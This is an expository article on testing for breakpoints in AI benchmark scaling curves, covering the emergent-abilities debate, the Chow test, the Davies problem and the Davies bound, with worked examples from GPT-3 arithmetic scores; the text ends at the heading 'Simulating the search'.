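# Testing for Breakpoints in AI Benchmark Scaling Curves

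## What it means to say that an ability appears at a certain model size

A scaling curve plots how well AI models of different sizes do at some task. Many of these curves climb steadily, but some stay flat across many small models and then rise steeply. Researchers have described the abilities measured by the second kind of curve as appearing suddenly once models pass a certain size. Breakpoint tests, which are much older than these models, check whether anything really changes at that size. A breakpoint is a value on the horizontal axis at which the relationship between the two plotted quantities changes. Agronomists look for one to learn how salty soil can get before a mustard crop starts to suffer. Testing for a breakpoint is hard in both fields because researchers don't know beforehand where it would be, and the significance tests in introductory textbooks assume its location is known.

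### Size, compute and the logarithmic axis

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic done in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, came in eight sizes between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the training compute as 2.25 × 10²⁰ FLOPs for the smallest and 3.14 × 10²³ for the largest, or about six operations per parameter per token.

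The GPT-3 models were all trained on the same amount of text, so compute rises with size, and a benchmark curve has much the same shape plotted against either. Between families, a larger model does not always take more compute. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and its Chinchilla only 70 billion, yet the two took almost the same compute because Chinchilla was trained on about four times as much text. Anyone claiming that an ability appears "at a certain size" therefore has to specify whether they mean parameter count or training compute.

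That axis is nearly always logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiplications, and the step from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters is as wide as the step from 10 billion to 100 billion. On an ordinary axis, seven of the eight GPT-3 models would fall in the first 8 percent of the width. Researchers also use a logarithmic axis because a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls roughly as a power of scale, and a power law becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, note that researchers have traced the effect of scale on prediction over more than seven orders of magnitude, a factor of more than ten million. A developer can fit the line to small models and estimate the loss of a large one before paying to train it.

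Most people care less about loss than about whether a model can add, translate or write a program. They test for these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark scores are harder to forecast than loss. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that loss on a broad body of text improves predictably with scale, while the score on a single task can rise sharply without warning.

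### Emergence

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argue that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extending the curve of the smaller models. On a plot, the score stays near chance until model size reaches some threshold, then rises well above chance.

Arithmetic is the standard example of an ability that appears at a certain model size. BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks, includes a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models score close to zero on it until 13 billion parameters (2 × 10²² FLOPs), and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion (10²³ FLOPs). The original GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports addition separately, with a score for every model size. Each model answered 2,000 problems, with solved examples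 in the prompt, and only exactly correct answers counted.

| Parameters | Training FLOPs | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.25 × 10²⁰ | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 6.41 × 10²⁰ | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 1.37 × 10²¹ | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.38 × 10²¹ | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.77 × 10²¹ | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.20 × 10²² | 11.9% | 0.90% |
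| 13 billion | 2.31 × 10²² | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | 100% | 80.4% |

Accuracy on three-digit addition appears to jump at a certain model size, but that size is hard to locate. Over a fiftyfold increase in size, the number of correct answers out of 2,000 rises only from 3 to 18. The next model, with 13 billion parameters, gets 168 right, and the largest, with 175 billion, gets 1,608. Wei and colleagues place the jump at 13 billion parameters, where the score is still only 8.4 percent. Most of the rise happens somewhere between 13 and 175 billion, a range that takes up more than a third of the logarithmic axis and contains no models.

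The logarithmic axis also contributes to the appearance of a sudden jump. A score strictly proportional to parameter count, at 0.46 percentage points per billion, would be 3.1 percent at 6.7 billion parameters, 6.0 percent at 13 billion and about 80 percent at 175 billion, which is not far from the models' actual scores. That score would look flat and then steep on a logarithmic axis, even though it is a straight line on an ordinary one.

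The size at which an ability appears can differ between model families, as Wei and colleagues point out. Google's PaLM, at 62 billion parameters, beats random guessing on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models do not, possibly because of better training data. The label "emergent" was also assigned without a statistical test. Two of the paper's authors sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, put 67 of them in the emergent group, and conceded that "near-random" leaves room for judgement.

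A flat curve can also wrongly suggest that larger models will not do better. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it with one solved example in the prompt, and its developers suspected that the architecture was the cause. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change they had proposed.

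In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the apparent sharpness and unpredictability of emergent abilities both come from the way researchers score models. Under exact match, a five-digit answer earns nothing unless all five digits are right, so a model can get better at every digit long before its score rises. With partial credit, the scores for the same outputs improve smoothly. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and an all-or-nothing grade for multiple-choice questions. Small test sets can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly, because a model that succeeds once in 5,000 tries will usually score zero on a test of 2,000 questions.

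The reply did not settle the dispute. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Wei and others answered that only the right answer matters in arithmetic, and the computer scientist Tianshi Li objected that no one could yet predict which scores would show abrupt gains, or when. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the 2022 definition, alongside the objection. Newer work has turned to changes during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports abilities that appear abruptly and at random training steps, while the loss falls smoothly.

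### A jump, a kink and a steep smooth rise

"It appears suddenly" can describe three different curves. Suppose we test eight models, each twice the size of the one before, and the largest scores 50 percent. The table below shows three invented sets of scores that reach 50 percent at the eighth model, and the bottom row continues each pattern to a ninth.

| Parameters | Jump | Kink | Steep smooth rise |
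|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 1% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 0.2 billion | 2% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 billion | 3% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 0.8 billion | 4% | 4% | 1.2% |
| 1.6 billion | 5% | 5% | 3.6% |
| 3.2 billion | 48% | 20% | 10% |
| 6.4 billion | 49% | 35% | 25% |
| 12.8 billion | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25.6 billion (forecast) | 51% | 65% | 75% |

A jump is a change of level. The score rises by one point per doubling of model size, then by 43 points between 1.6 and 3.2 billion parameters, and then by one point per doubling again. The jump is visible only after it has happened. The next model should score 51 percent, and these data give no reason to expect a second jump.

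At a kink, the slope changes but the line stays connected. Gains go from one point per doubling to fifteen and stay there, which puts the next model at 65 percent. The smaller models, which are cheaper to train, no longer help with the forecast, so it rests on the few points past the kink. Wei and colleagues report something similar in LaMDA's loss on three text-generation tasks. The loss kept improving while the benchmark score stayed near zero, with an "elbow" at the size where the score began to rise sharply.

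The steep smooth rise has no breakpoint. Each doubling of model size triples the odds of a right answer, from the first model to the last. The odds are one to nine at 3.2 billion parameters, one to three at 6.4 billion, and even at 12.8 billion. The next model should reach 75 percent accuracy and the one after that 90 percent. Good measurements of the small models would therefore have been enough to forecast the rise, but they would have had to be very precise, because a model with 0.05 percent accuracy gets only about one problem right in 2,000.

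All of these curves show an ability that small models lack and large models have. They differ in whether the ability was predictable, and in whether a score of 50 percent today implies 51 or 75 percent for the next model. Someone with results from only the five smallest models could not have distinguished the jump from the kink, and would have forecast 6 percent for the sixth model in both cases.

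### The vocabulary of testing

Real scores are noisy, so telling the shapes apart takes a statistical test. The terms used in such tests are easier to learn by comparing two scores than by studying a whole curve. On three-digit addition, the GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters solved 9 of 2,000 problems, and the one with 760 million solved 6. The question is whether the larger model is really worse or the difference is just noise.

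The null hypothesis is the no-change answer: both models have the same underlying success rate, and the gap is luck. A test statistic reduces the data to one number that grows as they depart from the null hypothesis. A common choice here is

z = |p₁ − p₂| / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, p̄ is their average and n is the number of problems each model faced. The top is the gap, and the bottom is the typical gap that luck alone would produce. For these two models z is 0.78. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. It comes to 0.44, so two equally able models would show a gap this wide nearly half the time. For the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, with 18 and 168 right answers, z is 11.3 and the p-value is far below one in a billion. (The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, which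 is rough, because both models faced the same problems.)

A test gives a false positive when it detects a change that is not there. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis whenever the p-value falls below 0.05 will get a false positive in one out of twenty tests where nothing has changed, on average, but only if the p-values are accurate.

Power is the chance that a test detects a change that is really there. If the 760-million-parameter model truly is worse by the margin in the data, a test with 2,000 problems would detect the difference about one time in eight. It would need about 26,000 problems per model to detect it four times in five. A large p-value from a test with so little power is poor evidence that nothing changed. Scaling studies also often have too few models, and more test items cannot make up for that. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language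 Models* (2026), for instance, describes its results as consistent with a sudden transition but its range of models as too limited for a definite conclusion.

The null hypothesis in a breakpoint test is that one straight line, on the chosen scale, describes all the models. The test statistic measures how much the fit improves when the line is allowed to break. Comparing two neighbouring models cannot establish a break. The 13-billion-parameter model clearly beats the 6.7-billion-parameter one at addition, but larger models would also do better if scores rose in a straight line. Rejecting the straight line is not enough either, since the scores could follow a steep, smooth curve.

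### The order of work

A researcher first states the claim in a form that data could contradict, specifying the ability, the axis, and whether the change is supposed to be a jump or a kink. The researcher then chooses a score, because exact match can create a break in the curve that disappears under partial credit. Before running the test, the researcher gathers enough models, spaced closely enough on both sides of the suspected break. The test's p-value must account for the search over possible breakpoints. If the test rejects the straight line, the researcher still has to compare the broken line with smooth curves that could have produced the same points.

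The order of the steps matters because each one offers choices. A researcher who looks at the curve first and then picks the score and axis that make it look most broken has in effect run many tests and reported one, so the one-in-twenty false positive rate no longer applies.

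## Why an ordinary significance test fails when the breakpoint is unknown

A researcher who suspects a kink in a scaling curve can write the claim as a single equation, the kink model:

y = a + b·x + d·(x − ψ)₊ + noise

Here y is a model's score, x is the logarithm of its scale, and ψ (psi) is the value of x at the breakpoint. The small plus sign means "or zero, if this is negative", so the third term is zero below the breakpoint and grows in proportion to the distance above it. The number a is the score at x = 0, b is the slope below the breakpoint, and d is the change in slope, so the slope above the breakpoint is b + d. The noise term covers everything else that affects the score.

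The invented kink in the previous section fits this equation exactly. If x counts doublings from 0.1 billion parameters, then a = 1, b = 1, d = 14 and ψ = 4, which is 1.6 billion parameters. For a jump, the third term is instead zero below ψ and a constant above it, but testing for a jump has the same problem as testing for a kink.

The null hypothesis is that the regression coefficient d is zero, and any statistics package will print a p-value for it. That p-value is correct if the researcher knew ψ beforehand, but it is wrong, often badly, if the researcher found ψ by looking for the best fit.

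### When the breakpoint is fixed in advance

When ψ is fixed, (x − ψ)₊ can be computed for every data point, so the kink model is an ordinary regression with three coefficients. If d = 0, the estimate of d divided by its standard error follows a known distribution, so the usual tables apply.

The best-known test of this kind is the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960. It splits the data at a chosen point and fits a separate straight line on each side. The two lines need not meet, so it can detect a jump as well as a kink. The test compares the squared errors of the two lines with those of a single line through all the data:

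F = [(E₀ − E₁ − E₂)/2] / [(E₁ + E₂)/(n − 4)]

E₀ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, E₁ and E₂ are the sums around the two separate lines, and n is the number of data points. The 2 is the number of coefficients the second line adds, and the 4 is the total number of coefficients in both lines. If nothing changes at the split and the noise is normal with constant variance, F follows the F-distribution with 2 and n − 4 degrees of freedom.

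The standard distribution is valid only if the researcher chooses the split without using the data. Hansen (1992) discusses the options for economic time series. A researcher can split at an arbitrary point such as the middle, which is valid but will miss many real changes. Plotting the data and splitting where they seem to change makes the standard distribution invalid. Splitting at a known event may have the same problem. In Hansen's example, economists think the oil shock of 1974 slowed growth because they saw growth slow afterwards, so a Chow test at 1974 uses a date that the data suggested.

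The same objection applies to scaling curves. Wei and colleagues located GPT-3's arithmetic jump by looking at the plotted scores, so a Chow test at 13 billion parameters on those same eight scores would use the data both to choose the breakpoint and to test it. A test at that size on a different model family would be legitimate, but the threshold for an ability can differ between families, so a negative result would be weak evidence about GPT-3. A developer could also choose the split before anyone saw the scores, for example at the size above which the architecture changes.

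Most claims of emergence come with no such outside information.

### The Davies problem

Suppose the null hypothesis is true, so that d = 0. The third term of the kink model is then zero wherever the breakpoint ψ is. A breakpoint at 1 billion parameters and one at 100 billion give identical predictions for every AI model, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Fitting the kink model will always produce an estimate of ψ, but here noise alone determines its value.

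King and Shively (1991), in *Locally Optimal Testing When a Nuisance Parameter Is Present*, define the problem in general terms. They consider a distribution that depends on two parameters and a test of whether the first is zero. The second is a nuisance parameter, one that the test is not about but has to deal with. If it drops out of the distribution whenever the first is zero, it is "present only under the alternative". In the kink model, d is the first parameter and ψ is the second. Statisticians call this the Davies problem, after Robert Davies, who published a way of handling it in 1977. It also arises in problems without breakpoints, such as King and Shively's test of whether the relationship between gold prices and interest rates drifts over time. There, the second parameter is the speed at which a drift would fade, which has no meaning if there is no drift.

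A standard significance test measures how much the fit improves when the extra parameters are free. In large samples, this improvement is supposed to follow a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables. The proof relies on the fitting error being shaped approximately like a bowl near the true parameter values, with a single lowest point. More data make the bowl steeper, and the estimates settle at the bottom. The proof fails when d = 0 because every value of ψ then fits equally well. The error surface is flat in the direction of ψ, so the estimate of ψ never settles, however much data arrive.

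The right number of degrees of freedom is also unclear. The null hypothesis sets one parameter to zero, which suggests one, but it removes two parameters from the model, which suggests two. Neither gives a reliable p-value. *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold* (Hansen, 2015) uses 218 years of American data to test whether economic growth slows once government debt passes some share of national income. The best-fitting kink was at 43.8 percent, with a test statistic of 5.66. A chi-squared table with one degree of freedom gives a p-value of 0.017, which would look like fairly strong evidence for a debt threshold, and a table with two gives 0.059. Hansen's simulation, which repeats the search for the best kink on artificial data without one, gives 0.15, meaning that chance would produce a result this strong about one time in seven.

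The standard tests also lose their usual justification, which is that they are the most powerful tests available in large samples. Andrews and Ploberger (1994), in *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is Present Only Under the Alternative*, point out that the classical proofs of this do not apply here. They derive new tests that are optimal in terms of average power, and the likelihood ratio test is not among them.

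### The search effect

Estimating ψ by best fit on this flat surface means trying many breakpoints and keeping the one with the largest statistic. The largest of many noisy statistics is usually bigger than a typical one.

Suppose five models, each ten times the size of the one before, have true scores on a straight line, of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. Noise with a standard deviation of one point happens to move the scores to 11, 18, 30, 40 and 51. With the models numbered from x = 0 to x = 4, a researcher can test for a kink at each of the three middle ones. The statistic for d, its estimate divided by its standard error, is 2.21 at x = 1, 1.20 at x = 2 and 0.95 at x = 3. A researcher who had chosen x = 2 in advance would get a p-value of 0.23 and find no significant kink. One who tested all three and reported only the largest statistic would claim a kink at x = 1 with a p-value of 0.027.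 The correct p-value for that search is about 0.06, the probability that at least one of the three statistics would reach 2.21 in absolute value if there were no kink.

Real searches usually cover more candidates. Muggeo (2008), in *segmented*, a guide to a widely used software package for fitting broken lines, reports that classical tests produce false positives at about three to five times the nominal rate. A test with a nominal error rate of 5 percent would therefore find a breakpoint where none exists roughly 15 to 25 percent of the time. In Muggeo's example, on how the risk of Down syndrome rises with the mother's age, the package estimates a breakpoint at 31 years and prints a statistic of 11.8 for the change in slope. It prints "NA" for the p-value to prevent this mistake.

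The penalty for searching over dates grows with the number of coefficients tested. In the lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) tests whether any of seven coefficients changes at an unknown date. The largest statistic over all dates is 27, which has a p-value of 0.008 after allowing for the search. An ordinary chi-squared table with seven degrees of freedom would give about 0.0003. There is still evidence for a break, but the correct p-value is some twenty-five times larger than the ordinary one.

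Particle physicists face the same problem when they look for a new particle without knowing its mass. One of the papers announcing the Higgs boson reported an excess of 5.9 standard deviations at the mass where it was most significant, and about 5.1 after correcting for a search from 110 to 600 GeV, a unit of particle mass. The correction raised the p-value by a factor of nearly a hundred. Davies quotes the passage on his web page *Seminars and Conference Papers* and remarks that the correction method seems to come from his 1977 paper.

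A search over benchmarks, for the task whose curve looks most broken, inflates the error rate again on top of all this.

### The test statistic as a random curve

To correct for the search for a breakpoint, a researcher has to know how the statistics at different candidates are correlated. Three independent tests at the 5 percent level would give at least one false positive 14 percent of the time (1 − 0.95³). But tests for a kink at neighbouring sizes use the same scores and check for nearly the same pattern, so they tend to give the same result.

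The relationship can be worked out exactly. For a given ψ, start with the column of values of (x − ψ)₊, one for each model. Part of this column is itself a straight line in x, which a and b could fit just as well. Remove that part by fitting a line to the column and keeping what is left over. Call the leftovers rᵢ(ψ), one for each model i. They are the part of the kink that no straight line can imitate, and the statistic for d is

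S(ψ) = Σ rᵢ(ψ)·yᵢ / (σ·√Σ rᵢ(ψ)²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the sums run over the models. If there is no kink, each score yᵢ is a point on a straight line plus noise. The leftovers cancel any straight line, so only the noise remains. Under the null hypothesis, then, S(ψ) is a weighted sum of the noise values, and changing ψ changes the weights but not the noise.

If the noise is normal, each S(ψ) is normal too, with mean 0 and variance 1. Any set of them, at however many candidates, is jointly normal because all are weighted sums of the same normal variables. That is the definition of a Gaussian process: a random curve whose heights at any chosen points are jointly normal. The correlation between the heights at two candidates, ψ and φ, is

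correlation = Σ rᵢ(ψ)·rᵢ(φ) / √(Σ rᵢ(ψ)² · Σ rᵢ(φ)²)

It depends only on the sizes of the models, so a researcher can calculate it before testing any of them.

For the five equally spaced models, the candidate breakpoint at x = 1 has the column 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. The best-fitting line has the values −0.4, 0.4, 1.2, 2.0, 2.8 at those points, and subtracting it leaves 0.4, −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2. The same calculation applies to the other candidates.

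| Candidate ψ | Column (x − ψ)₊ | What is left after removing a line | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.4, −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0.4, −0.1, −0.6, −0.1, 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.2, 0, −0.2, −0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 |

For candidates 1 and 2, the products of each model's two leftovers add up to 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.12 + 0 + 0.08 = 0.40. Dividing by √(0.40 × 0.70) gives a correlation of 0.76. Candidates 2 and 3 have the same correlation by symmetry. For candidates 1 and 3, the products add up to 0.20, and dividing by √(0.40 × 0.40) gives a correlation of 0.50.

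The table also shows why the example gave a false alarm, which is that the noise happened to resemble a kink at the second model. The noise was +1, −2, 0, 0, +1. Multiplying each value by the matching leftover for candidate 1 and adding the results gives 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.4, and 1.4/√0.40 is 2.21.

With these correlations, when there is no kink, the largest of the three statistics in absolute value still exceeds 1.96, the usual 5 percent cut-off, about 11 percent of the time. This false positive rate is lower than the 14 percent for three independent tests but more than twice the nominal 5 percent. Testing candidates outside the range from 1 to 3 would not raise it, because a kink anywhere between the two smallest models produces the same pattern as a kink at the second smallest. Adding candidates between the middle models would raise it only slightly, because their statistics correlate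 strongly with those of their neighbours.

Hansen's 2015 paper proves that in large samples the kink test statistic behaves like the maximum of a squared and scaled Gaussian process, even if the noise is not normal. Collecting more data therefore does not make the chi-squared distribution valid. The correlations within this process depend on how the x values are spread out, so each study needs its own critical values, calculated either by simulation or with an upper bound that Davies derived.

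With only five or ten models, a scaling study can't rely much on the large-sample result, so the noise must be roughly normal for the theory to hold. The noise level σ is also rarely known. A researcher who estimates it from the scatter around the fitted line has very few points to use, which makes large values of S even more common. Davies (2002), in *Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative*, extended his earlier results to linear models with unknown noise variance.

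### Indices that are not tests

Researchers who study emergence have mostly measured how broken a curve looks without asking how broken it would look by chance. The most widely used measure comes from BIG-Bench, whose developers called it "breakthroughness". For scores y₁, y₂ and so on, in order of model size, it is

B = sign(argmax y − argmin y) · (max y − min y) / √median((yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

Breakthroughness is positive if the best-scoring model is larger than the worst-scoring one. Its magnitude is the range of the scores divided by the typical step from one model to the next, which is based on the median of the squared steps. A companion index, linearity, uses the mean instead. One huge step greatly raises the mean but barely changes the median, so a curve with a single big rise has high breakthroughness and low linearity.

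GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition range over 80.25 points, and the median step is 0.25 points, so B is 321. On two-digit addition, B is 33. Whether either number counts as large depends on the choice of cut-off. Schaeffer and colleagues used this formula, which they called the "emergence score", to sort through the BIG-Bench results with a cut-off of 100. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that this was too strict and suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might reasonably count too. They give the example of four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, which they think still suggests a discontinuous jump. The median step there is 10 points, so B is 8.5, which is below even their looser cut-off. Arguing about cut-offs can't settle this, because nobody has said how often a straight line plus noise would exceed 8.5, 20 or 100. Schaeffer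 and colleagues wrote that the score "only suggests emergence", and checked it against tasks labelled by hand.

The index has other weaknesses as evidence for a breakpoint. The invented jump and the invented kink from the previous section both score 49, although they imply very different forecasts. The steep smooth rise scores 21, although it has no breakpoint. Adding four smaller models to that smooth curve, each half the size of the last, raises B to about 183 without making the curve more abrupt, because the extra models add tiny steps near zero and lower the median. Noise near the floor also affects the median. On three-digit addition, B divides by a median step of 0.25 points, or five problems out of 2,000, which is about the gap that chance would produce between two equally weak models.

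Retraining the models can also change the result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models of each size hundreds of times on a counting task, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. They drew a scaling curve for each seed. The seed with the highest breakthroughness gave a textbook emergent curve, while the one with the highest linearity gave a steady climb. A scaling study that trains each size once gets only one such curve, so it can't tell whether other seeds would have given a different shape. A high breakthroughness score also doesn't mean that the ability arrived suddenly in training. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) tracked accuracy on BIG-Bench tasks with high breakthroughness during each model's training and found that it grew fairly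 smoothly, despite large fluctuations.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, used a different rule, which looks for the sharpest angle in a curve. Their horizontal axis is training time, not model size, but the rule would work on either:

break(f, Δ) = argmaxₜ {[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]}

Here f is the quantity being tracked, t is the training step and Δ is a chosen number of steps, such as 5,000. The first bracket is the rise just after t and the second is the rise just before it. The rule returns the t where the difference between them is largest, which is the point of greatest acceleration.

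The rule assumes that a break exists and only estimates where it is, so it always returns one. For the five noisy scores above, with Δ equal to one model, the difference is 5 at the second model, −2 at the third and 1 at the fourth, so the rule reports a break at the second model even though the data came from a straight line. Chen and colleagues had other evidence for their break. They studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, and found that it began to track grammatical relations at a consistent time in three separate training runs. When they suppressed that behaviour during training, the grammatical abilities that normally follow it did not develop.

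A researcher could turn either rule into a test by simulating many straight-line curves with realistic noise at the same model sizes, applying the rule to each, and counting how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. For the sharpest-angle rule, the researcher would compare the size of the largest angle, because its location isn't evidence that a break exists.

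## Computing a valid p-value for the largest statistic

The statistic S(ψ) forms a random curve over the candidate breakpoints ψ, and a researcher looking for a kink reports its highest point, M. The correct p-value is the probability that the curve would reach M anywhere in the search range if there were no kink. Robert Davies derived an upper limit on this probability, now known as the Davies bound, in three papers with almost the same title. He summarises them in *Abstracts of papers*. The 1977 paper covers normally distributed statistics, the 1987 paper adds chi-squared statistics and a quick approximation, and the 2002 paper covers regressions with unknown noise variance.

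### The Davies bound

Going from left to right across the search range, the curve can exceed a level c only if it is already above c at the left end, or if it starts below c and crosses upwards at least once. The probability of exceeding c is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities of these two events.

At the left end S is a standard normal variable, so it is above c with probability Φ(−c), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The probability of at least one upward crossing is harder to find, but it can't be larger than the expected number of crossings, which counts a curve with two crossings twice. This gives

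P(max S > c) ≤ Φ(−c) + expected number of upward crossings of c

When c is high, the expected number is a close bound on the p-value, because a curve that reaches c once rarely does so again. According to *Testing One Hypothesis Multiple times* (2017), the bound becomes sharp as c grows, provided that the statistics at widely separated candidate breakpoints are nearly independent. When c is low, the bound is loose and can exceed 1, but an accurate p-value is unnecessary for a statistic as small as 0.5.

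Rice's formula, which Stephen Rice published in 1944, gives the expected number of crossings. To cross c within a very short stretch of the axis, the curve must be just below c and climbing. The expected number of crossings per unit of ψ is therefore the probability density of S at c, multiplied by the average slope of the curve when its height is c, with downward slopes counted as zero. *Gaussian Process-based calculation of look-elsewhere trials factor* (2022) gives the formula in this general form, which also holds for non-normal random curves.

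For the kink statistic, both factors are simple. The density of a standard normal variable at c is e^(−c²/2)/√(2π). The slope is also normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation that we can call λ(ψ). It doesn't depend on the height: if high points tended to slope upwards and low points downwards, the spread of S would increase along the axis, but its variance is 1 everywhere. The average of a normal variable with its negative values set to zero is its standard deviation divided by √(2π). Multiplying the two factors gives λ(ψ)·e^(−c²/2)/(2π) crossings per unit of ψ, and adding these up over the search range gives the bound in Davies's 1977 paper:

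P(max S > c) ≤ Φ(−c) + (R/2π)·e^(−c²/2), where R = ∫λ(ψ)dψ

R measures how much the curve is expected to fluctuate over the range. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) calls it the curve's total "oscillation budget". Like the correlations between candidates, R depends only on the model sizes.

R also has a geometric meaning that makes it easy to calculate. The weights that S(ψ) puts on the models' scores form a unit vector with one entry per model, and R is the total angle this vector turns through as ψ moves. For a kink, the vector turns within a single plane while ψ is between two neighbouring models, so the angle for that stretch is the arccosine of the correlation between the statistics at its ends. In the example of five equally spaced models, the statistics at neighbouring candidates had a correlation of 0.76, which gives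 an angle of 0.71 radians. The range has two such stretches, so R is 1.43.

The largest statistic in that example was 2.21. The bound is 0.013 + 0.020 = 0.033 for a kink in one direction, and 0.066 after doubling to allow for kinks in either direction. The direct calculation for the three candidates gave about 0.06. The bound is only slightly higher, and part of the difference arises because it also allows for breakpoints between the models.

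### The quick version

Davies's 1987 paper avoids calculating R by estimating it from the curve itself. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Over the whole range, the total up-and-down movement of S should therefore average √(2/π)·R. Statisticians call this movement the total variation, V. With K candidates it is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbours:

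V = |S(ψ₂) − S(ψ₁)| + |S(ψ₃) − S(ψ₂)| + … + |S(ψ_K) − S(ψ_K₋₁)|

Replacing R with V·√(π/2), and c with the observed maximum M, gives the usual formula:

p ≤ Φ(−M) + V·e^(−M²/2)/√(8π)

For a two-sided test, M is the largest absolute value of S, and the researcher doubles the result.

Suppose the statistics at five candidate breakpoints are 0.4, 1.3, 2.5, 2.1 and 1.9. The largest is M = 2.5, and the total variation is 0.9 + 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.7. The first term, Φ(−2.5), is 0.0062. In the second, e^(−3.125) is 0.0439 and √(8π) is 5.01, so the term is 2.7 × 0.0439/5.01 = 0.0237. The terms add up to 0.0299, and doubling that gives a two-sided p-value of 0.060, so the kink is not significant at the 5 percent level. A researcher who ignored the search would have reported a two-sided p-value of 0.012, which is significant at that level.

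The cruder Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of candidates, gives almost the same answer here, 0.062. If the researcher added five more candidates between the existing ones, and each new statistic fell between the values of its neighbours, V would stay at 2.7 and the Davies p-value at 0.060. The Bonferroni p-value would double to 0.124, because the correction ignores the correlation between neighbouring statistics.

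A grid that is too coarse can miss the peak. Without the candidate at 2.5, for example, the other four statistics give M = 2.1, V = 1.9 and a p-value of 0.12. Muggeo reports that 5 to 10 candidates usually suffice.

The quick version estimates the bound, because V comes from one observed curve. If that curve happens to be unusually flat, the p-value will be too small. According to Grosso and colleagues, Davies checked the formula by simulation and found it an excellent approximation.

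In the example, the correction multiplied the p-value by 4.8, but this factor grows roughly in proportion to M when M is large, so a fixed multiplier can't replace the formula. A very strong result therefore needs a larger correction than a borderline one, but it is also more likely to remain significant afterward.

### Few models and unknown noise

Everything so far assumes that the researcher knows the noise level σ. When σ has to come from the scatter of a few scores around the best-fitting kink, a lucky fit can make it much too small. When the breakpoint is fixed in advance, Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal, allows for this. Davies extended the bound to the case where the breakpoint is unknown too. If R is known, counting crossings as before gives

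p ≤ P(T > M) + (R/2π)·(1 + M²/ν)^(−(ν−1)/2)

Here M is the largest t statistic, and T has a t distribution with ν = n − 3 degrees of freedom, since the kink model has three coefficients when ψ is fixed. As ν grows, the last factor approaches e^(−M²/2) and the formula converges to the earlier one.

The difference is large in small samples. In the five-model example, the true σ was 1, but the scatter around the best kink gives an estimate of 0.59. Using this estimate raises the largest statistic from 2.21 to 3.74. With two degrees of freedom, the ordinary two-sided p-value is 0.065. The bound is 0.23, more than three times the bound of 0.066 when σ was known.

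GPT-3's eight model sizes are a more realistic example. R depends on the sizes and not on the scores, and it equals 1.84 when the x-axis is the logarithm of parameter count. At the 5 percent level, the largest t statistic must exceed about 3.8, compared with 2.57 for a breakpoint fixed in advance. For two-digit addition, where scores run from 2 to 100 percent, the best-fitting kink is at 3.4 billion parameters, and its t statistic of 4.25 exceeds the threshold. The ordinary p-value is 0.008 and the bound is 0.036. The quick large-sample formula, with V = 4.9, would give 0.0003, which is too small by a factor of more than 100.

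The p-value of 0.036 is not strong evidence of a kink. The calculation assumes that the noise is equally large for every model, which is doubtful when five of the eight scores are below 10 percent. It also doesn't correct for picking arithmetic because its curve looks broken. And the test would also reject a straight line if the true relationship curved smoothly upward.

### Simulating the search

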